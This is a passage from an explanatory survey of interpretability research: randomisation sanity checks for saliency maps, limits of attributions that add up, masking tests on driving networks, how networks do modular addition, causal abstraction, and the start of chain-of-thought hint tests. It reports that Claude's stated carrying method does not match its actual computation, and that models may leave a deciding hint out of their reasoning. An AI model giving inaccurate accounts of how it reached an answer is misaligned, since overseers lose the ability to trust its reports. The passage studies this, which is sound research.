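| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | still looks like the original, but positive and negative values are scrambled | still shows the shape of the input, with changed signs |
| Guided Backpropagation | almost unchanged | changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided GradCAM, which is partly built from Guided Backpropagation, also gave nearly the same map for a random network as for the trained one.

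This result means that such a map is not evidence of what the trained network relies on. The same map cannot correctly describe both a network that recognises birds by their beaks and one that doesn't recognise birds at all.

The maps can still look sensible because the picture supplies the shapes. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps strikingly resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without a network. They explained the resemblance for a network with a single layer of filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter units are active. In an evenly coloured area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

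Saliency methods that multiply the gradient by the input have an even simpler source of structure. In the test images of handwritten digits, the black background pixels have a value of zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero. Only the digit can be coloured in the map, so its shape appears whatever the network has learned.

### Disputes about the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures can determine the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network does. Even a perfect method would then mark the digit for both networks.

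They therefore built tasks in which correct maps had to differ. In one, some pictures contained a rectangle or a circle next to the digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group of five classes. In their example maps, Guided Backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. It marked only the espresso for the network trained on pairs, but both photographs for a random network.

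So Guided Backpropagation does not ignore the network altogether. But the maps that Adebayo and colleagues looked at, such as the map for an ordinary photograph of one bird, still look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so a reader can't use them to find out what it learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but worry that it may be too weak to choose between methods, because both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass it on suitable tasks.

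Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also gives noisy maps good scores. Researchers usually score a method by how similar its maps look before and after randomisation, with lower similarity counting as better. Two maps of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. The gradients of deep networks are rather noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

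A faithful map may also rightly stay similar when only the later layers are random. If the earlier layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can respond to it either. Strong signals from the earlier layers also tend to stay dominant. If one unit is ten times as active as another, and each gets a random weight from the same bell curve centred on zero, the weaker unit makes the larger contribution in only about 6% of draws. Some networks have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its class scores remained correlated with the original ones and the map barely changed, as it should. These arguments are weaker when every weight is random, because no trained layer is left.

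Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by blurring the 30 regions that each map marked most strongly, one after another, and tracking how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

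The two results are compatible. Classifiers often use the main object in a picture, so a tool that outlines the main object will often mark pixels that matter, even if it uses no information from the network. It would fail on the classifier that uses a tag in the corner, which is where someone needs it. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers can use randomisation to test whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not use the scores to rank the methods that pass.

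Whether a method passes the randomisation test also depends on how researchers compare the two maps. Binder and colleagues report that integrated gradients, which had seemed to fail, passes if the comparison keeps the sign of each value. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports another example, from a network that produces its own maps. After full randomisation, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, where 1 is the maximum. But the correlation between the two rankings of the patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, if two pixels have the values 5 and 6 in one map and 6 and 5 in the other, the similarity is 0.98, although the rankings are opposite.

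*Playing the network backward* (2026) reran the test on newer methods and found the reverse problem in LIME and a version of SHAP. After full randomisation, the outlines in their maps kept a similarity of about 0.86, but the ranking of the pixels changed a great deal. Both methods first divide the picture into patches using only the picture, so randomising the network doesn't change the patch outlines.

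Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One averages over several noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the score. The other replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the weights are random. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, a method can pass and still be uninformative, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

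### What attributions that add up can hide

Integrated gradients and SHAP have a property that makes their numbers look trustworthy. In the two-pixel example, integrated gradients gave 1 and 0.2, which add up to the whole score of 1.2. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if this always holds:

Σⱼ *φⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − (average of *f* over the baseline)

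Here *φⱼ* is the attribution of feature *j*, *f*(*x*) is the model's output, and the baseline is the input or set of inputs used for comparison. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

People usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little, and neither property helps answer that. For example, suppose the input is a single pixel with brightness *v* = 0.5 and the baseline is black. Completeness alone then fixes the pixel's attribution at *f*(0.5) − *f*(0).

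| Model | Output | Attribution at *v* = 0.5 | Change in output when *v* rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *v* | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| B | 3*v* up to 0.25, then 1 − *v* | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.5 − *v* up to 0.25, then *v* | 0 | +0.1 |

Models A and B get the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises A's output and lowers B's. Model C behaves exactly like A around 0.5, yet its attribution is zero, which most readers would take to mean that the pixel doesn't matter. The plain gradient gets all three right (1, −1 and 1) because it uses only the model's behaviour at 0.5. The complete methods also depend on the output for a black pixel, far from that point.

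Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input and with any number of features, as long as the class of models is rich enough to contain curves that bend like B and C. Ordinary neural networks are. Whichever two behaviours a user wants to distinguish, some model has the first, another has the second, and both get the same attribution. For any rule that reads the answer off the attribution, it follows that

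specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When the question is whether the output depends on a feature, sensitivity is the probability of detecting a real dependence, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none. Both must be guaranteed for every model in the class. A rule with a guaranteed sensitivity of at least 90% therefore has a guaranteed specificity of at most 10%. Ignoring the attribution and answering "yes" at random 90% of the time would do equally well.

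The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often trained networks behave like B or C. All the common methods describe a linear model correctly, and training might favour models that are nearly linear around most inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range.

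SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both on the direction of the effect and on whether there was much of one. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, so those experiments give little evidence about whether a map can point to a region as large as a copyright tag, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

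Their alternative is to change the input and run the model many times. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to test whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with 92% probability and never report one that isn't there. A similar guarantee for a watermark of ten pixels, all of which may change at once, takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for one watermark, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

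*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) suggests that attribution methods are also weak in practice at predicting the direction of an effect. It compared the attributions for 116 features of a model's internal activity with the measured effects of altering those features. For SHAP and integrated gradients, estimated and measured importance had a modest correlation of 0.25 to 0.28, more than chance would explain. Neither method significantly predicted whether an effect would be positive or negative.

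A different limit applies when inputs are correlated. In the 100 logged braking scenes, the pedestrian and the brake lights always appeared together, so one training run could produce a network that relies on the pedestrian and another could produce one that relies on the lights. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a four-line, computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking of the features can be faithful to each network, stay the same across networks that fit equally well, and put every pair of features in order. Someone explaining what one car did loses little by letting the ranking vary across networks, since the explanation only has to fit the network in that car.

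### Comparing explanations with chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis had tested so many spots that some of them passed by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which retells the story, argues that explanations of neural networks need the same protection against luck, and turns the randomisation test into a statistical one. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to *B* random networks of the same design, give each explanation a score for how well it fits, and calculate

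*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. For a saliency map, the score could be the correlation between the map's values and the measured effects of changing the pixels. This would avoid much of the dispute over similarity measures, because it compares each map with its own network rather than with another map.

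*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests probes rather than saliency maps. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. In every layer of BERT, a language model, probes told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But probes on 100 random versions of BERT also did well, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than these, though the effect grew in the later layers. Other methods have produced similar false findings, including sparse autoencoders, which have extracted apparently meaningful features from random networks.

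Random networks are only one possible comparison. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes significance tests against random or naive explanations as a common strategy. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) calculates *p*-values for the saliency maps of networks that work on linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. It treats the input as a true signal plus random noise. A low *p*-value means that noise in the input is unlikely to have produced the marked pattern, but an untrained network could still have produced the same map.

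The usual tests often can't distinguish a saliency map from randomly chosen pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found this for several tests that alter the marked pixels and record the effect. It attributes part of the problem to altered images that look unlike anything in training, which can disrupt a network's output regardless of which pixels were changed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the result also depends on how large the removed regions are and what replaces them. It also cites an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the most strongly marked pixels and retrained the network each time, so that the altered images were no longer unfamiliar. Several attribution methods then did about as well as a random ranking.

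### Moving and masking parts of the road

PilotNet is a network built by NVIDIA that takes a picture from a car's front camera and outputs a steering command. It learned from recordings of human drivers. The command is 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn, so it is 0 when the car drives straight. Because the output is a number and not a label, researchers can measure how much each change to the picture changes the command.

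Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, made saliency maps for PilotNet without using gradients. They averaged the activity of all the filters in each convolutional layer. Then they enlarged the last layer's average to the size of the layer before it, multiplied it by that layer's average, and repeated this until they reached the input image. The map is brightest where the network was active in every layer. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), driving researchers had hardly used gradients for saliency maps even by 2020.

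The maps marked lane lines and the lower edges of cars. On roads without lines, they marked parked cars or the grass at the roadside. In one picture they left out a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. The maps look sensible for driving, but they are computed using only the convolutional layers. Three later layers turn the activity into a steering command, and they play no part in the maps. Replacing those layers' weights with random numbers would leave the maps unchanged, so the maps alone can't show what the steering depends on.

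Bojarski and colleagues therefore widened the marked regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways while leaving the background in place. They also shifted only the background, and then the whole picture. Across 200 pictures, shifting the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole picture. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

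This experiment is stronger evidence than the maps because it measures the steering itself and could have contradicted them. If PilotNet had steered by the skyline, shifting the background would have changed its steering. But the experiment supports a claim about PilotNet more than it supports the mapping method. A program that marked lane lines and cars in every picture, without any access to PilotNet, might have passed the same test. The experiment also moved the lines, the cars and a margin around them together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

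*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested the regions one by one. Its network divides the picture into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The network multiplies the information from each cell by its weight before working out the steering, so the attention map, unlike PilotNet's map, is part of the calculation. Adding attention did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On seven hours of driving data from the company Comma.ai, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a setting, and 2.54 degrees without it.

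A high weight means that a cell's information passes to the next stage, but it may not affect the steering prediction. Kim and Canny compare this to peripheral vision. The network may give weight to a bush because road signs often stand in such places, and the later layers may then extract nothing useful from it. To find the regions that did affect the prediction, Kim and Canny grouped the attended points into clusters, blacked out one cluster at a time in the picture, and measured how much worse the prediction became. They then removed from the map any cluster that had no effect.

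They used three datasets, about 16 hours of driving in all, and report the share of removed clusters for two of them. It was 62% for the Comma.ai recordings and 58% for an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre. In both, more than half of the clusters the attention maps marked had no detectable effect on the steering prediction.

Some of the discarded clusters may have mattered. If the left or right lane line alone is enough to keep the car on course, blacking out either one changes little, so the test discards both. The test could also discard a region that was pulling the steering the wrong way, because hiding it would improve accuracy and Kim and Canny looked for a decrease. That would be a serious gap in a crash investigation, where investigators need to find the misleading region.

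Knowing which region a network uses also doesn't tell us what it computes from that region. Suppose one network steers towards the midpoint between the lane lines, and another uses only the right-hand line and stays 1.75 metres from it. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, both keep to the middle. If both lines move half a metre to the right, as in the shifting experiment, both networks move half a metre with them. Masking one line at a time would probably tell the networks apart, and so would a widening lane. If the right-hand line moves out by a metre at an exit, the first network drifts half a metre towards it and the second drifts the full metre.

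Masking has the same limit when both networks use the same object. Suppose blacking out the car in front changes the steering on a bend. The network may be following that car or steering to keep clear of it, and the filtered map marks the car in either case. Moving the car further to the right in the picture, with the road unchanged, would distinguish the two. A network that follows the car would steer right, and one that keeps clear of it would steer left.

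## How neural networks add numbers, and how many mechanisms fit

Masking part of the road can show that a network uses the lane lines to steer, but not what it computes from them. Researchers have traced the computation that networks use to add numbers.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do addition that wraps round at 113 instead of 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training sums but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

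By studying the network's weights, the researchers worked out how it adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle:

1. It turns *a* into the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and *b* into (cos *wb*, sin *wb*), where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers.
2. It combines the two points into the point for the sum:
   cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*
   sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*
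3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

On a clock face, *w* is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, the point (−1, 0). The formulas in step 2 give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of the number 2. In step 3, the answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

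With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network avoids such near-ties by adding the scores from five circles. It spaces the numbers differently on each circle, with *w* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360°/113. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

These formulas accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues used ablation to check that the network depended on the formulas. They split the output scores into waves of different frequencies and removed some of them. Removing any one of the five key frequencies clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing any other single frequency did no harm, and removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%.

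They ran the same test inside the network, where the account predicts that only ten directions of activity matter, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Erasing only those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to see learning that the accuracy scores did not show. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data and were largely in place by 9,400, while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same use of trigonometry in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, trained on sums written as pictures.

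### The same sums by a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other was the same except that its attention weights were constant. Both gave the right answers and placed the numbers on circles, but only the standard transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They call the other network's method the Pizza.

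A Pizza network averages the two points to get their midpoint. On a clock face, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 30°, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

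The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which the rest of the network can easily compute.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 7 and 1 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums are different. In general, the score for an answer *c* is

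|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The Clock's score has only the second factor, so only in a Pizza network should the score for the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in this score remained when the distance between the inputs was held fixed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention, so distance mattered a great deal there, and 0.85 for the standard transformer.

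With the constant-attention network reduced to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock could have taken 75% for a decent approximation, especially after seeing the circles. The network got only 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle but 91.4% with three, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

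When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, though some may have mixed the two. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them on lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis of how those networks add to later work.

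Whether such networks use different algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles and choose the answer whose angle fits best, so a brief enough description covers both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a description this general. Such a description may be enough to predict that a network will add correctly, but it wouldn't predict that a single-circle Pizza network fails on 7 + 1.

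### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Networks trained only to add are much simpler than a language model, which learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, calculates 36 + 59. They found two main paths that run at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

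When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. This explanation is partly right, since the model does use a memorised result for 6 + 9. But it leaves out the rough estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers didn't find. They traced the answer again in the longer conversation and found the same paths as before.

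Carrying always gives the right sum, so comparing the model's explanation with its correct answers could never have shown that the explanation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process that never required the two to agree. A model can also omit a cause from the reasoning it writes before answering.

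To find the paths, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's internal computation. This network has 30 million features, units that each ideally respond to one recognisable thing, and only a few are active at a time. People named the features by looking at what activated them. For addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output.

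An attribution graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. The researchers tested it by changing the model's own activity. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model output 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. Adding the remaining digit to itself could explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it doesn't explain why suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

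The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contains no sums. In one journal citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature also affects the last digit outside arithmetic exercises. The result is still consistent with carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

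The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they say they explained only a small fraction of the mechanism. The imitation doesn't reproduce the model's activity exactly, and the graph treats the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word over another. Some of the tests were also weaker than they look, because the way the researchers changed certain features guaranteed part of the predicted effect. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output, which this problem doesn't affect.

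Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in language models in terms of circles. They found internal patterns that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and suggested that the models use a version of the Clock. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so this may be largely the same mechanism in different terms. To decide, researchers need to define what it means for a network to use an algorithm.

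### Swapping values to test an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most developed definition. It compares a network with a much simpler algorithm, written as a few variables and the rules that connect them. Researchers propose which part of the network's activity corresponds to each variable. If the proposal is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory.

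The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. Suppose we want to know whether a network adds 36 and 59 by carrying or by the two paths. We run it on 42 + 21 and record the activity that seems to hold the sum of the last digits, 2 + 1 = 3. We then run it on 36 + 59, but replace the corresponding activity with what we recorded.

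| Algorithm | Value copied from 42 + 21 | Predicted answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | the ones add up to 3, so there is nothing to carry | 83 |
| Two paths | the last digit is 3, and the estimate stays near 92 | 93 |
| Either, if the activity is irrelevant | no effect | 95 |

Without the swap, both algorithms give 95. The swap distinguishes them because it creates a combination that doesn't otherwise occur, as the edited braking scenes do.

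A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, uses this share as a graded measure of how well an algorithm describes a network.

Researchers must also decide where in the network to look for a value. In the simplest case, the value has its own units, but more often it is spread over many units that also carry other information. Researchers then use an alignment map, a reversible transformation that rearranges a layer's activity so that the value is in one place. They apply the map, make the swap and reverse the map. They usually train the map until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts, then test it on new examples. Most studies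 allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the space of activity without bending it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these lead to a single explanation. They chose networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

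The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and then for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values always had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test, in a total of 159 different placements.

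As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different units, but a network with spare units may compute the same step twice, and then both explanations are right. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. In line with this, training the network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four functions.

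The problem also appeared with more complex data. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so they don't know how many circuits the whole network has.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict the same behaviour under every change anyone cares about, it may not matter which one we use. This reply works for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but less well for someone who wants to know whether a particular internal signal caused an output, because two explanations that pass the same tests can give opposite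 answers.

Researchers who want a single explanation can make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out, or combining several kinds of evidence. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more unit than an entirely different one.

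### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof requires that every input produces different activity in every layer, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough units in the right order for the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.

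This is because activity that differs for every input still identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can work like a codebook. For each pattern of activity, it lists the value that the algorithm's variable would have. For each swap, it lists a pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds, but only because the codebook contains the algorithm, which the network itself may not implement.

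This can happen in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. With a flexible, non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights. The largest model they tested learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match from the start of training.

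The flexible map therefore fails the randomisation test, as Guided Backpropagation did on photographs. Linear maps did better, because they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. Restricting the maps makes the test informative again, but only if the network stores its values in a way that a linear map can find. Several studies have found values that networks don't store linearly, and a researcher using only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a value is absent. In another experiment, a network had to judge whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. Linear maps could hardly find the intermediate results in its third layer, but non-linear maps found them in every layer. Without an assumption about how the network stores information, the experiment can't show which kind of map to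 trust.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The maps in their experiments did work on new examples, so this caveat is not a complete defence. But not every algorithm matched in practice. One that copied the first input stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to their non-linear map being too small.

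A more promising approach is to ask how complicated the map has to be. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps became good enough. If an algorithm matches a trained network through a simple map, but matches random networks only through a complicated one, training has probably produced something that resembles the algorithm. Researchers still have no principled way to decide how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies. They debated the same question earlier about probes and never settled it.

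### Whether short explanations exist to be found

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the steps by which a network turns input into output form an implicit explanation of its behaviour, whether or not anyone has extracted it. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer, so matching the network's output is not enough. By this standard, carrying the one is an unfaithful explanation of how Claude added 36 and 59, and the Clock is an unfaithful explanation of a Pizza network.

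They expect such explanations to be understandable, and their argument starts from generalisation. A network that does well on new data must have picked up some regularity in its training data, since nothing else would carry over. A regularity allows a shorter description, as when the equation for a pendulum replaces a long list of its positions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise says that good explanations compress observations by exploiting their regularities. A network that generalises should therefore contain some structure that is simpler than the data.

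But something can be shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a compressed computer file isn't easier to understand than the original. The last step, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, is therefore a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Without it, they argue, reverse-engineering networks is hopeless.

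Sceptics hold that some computations have no short description. This is true of memorised random answers. Suppose we assign each of the 12,769 pairs of Nanda's numbers a random answer from the 113 possibilities. Almost every table made this way takes about 12,769 × log₂ 113, or 87,000, bits to describe, and predicting the answers of a network that had memorised it would take a description about as long. The table for modular addition is the same size, but a one-line rule generates it.

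Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept this, because their conjecture covers only what networks generalise, and they allow that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Networks that generalise through a very large number of small rules are harder cases for their conjecture. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was massive complexity, even behind simple answers, and that only an overwhelmingly large graph seems able to describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. The two paths for 36 + 59 summarise such a graph. This summary predicts the results of some interventions well but misses others, such as the one that gave the answer 91.

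In at least one case, researchers found a short description where an earlier search had failed. Networks can also learn modular multiplication, and earlier researchers concluded that the method was less interpretable than the one for addition. They had split the network's activity into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done, and found every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this complexity came from using waves suited to addition. With the corresponding analysis for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the method turns out to be a form of addition.

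It works like a table of logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number with exponent 5 is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. A network that arranges the numbers on its circles by exponent can therefore multiply by adding angles as before.

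This supports the optimists, since a computation that looked complicated turned out to have a short description. But the researchers had a theory of the task to guide them, because mathematicians had long known about these exponents. No such theory exists for most of what a language model does.

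## Language models that leave a deciding hint out of their reasoning

Claude described carrying the 1 to add 36 and 59 only after it had given its answer. Many language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought. This reasoning seems to be better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterward, because the model generates the answer from both the question and the reasoning. But the answer may still depend on something in the question that the reasoning leaves out. To test for this, researchers add a hint that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

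### Asking the same question with a hint

The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the questions on which the answer switched to the hinted option.
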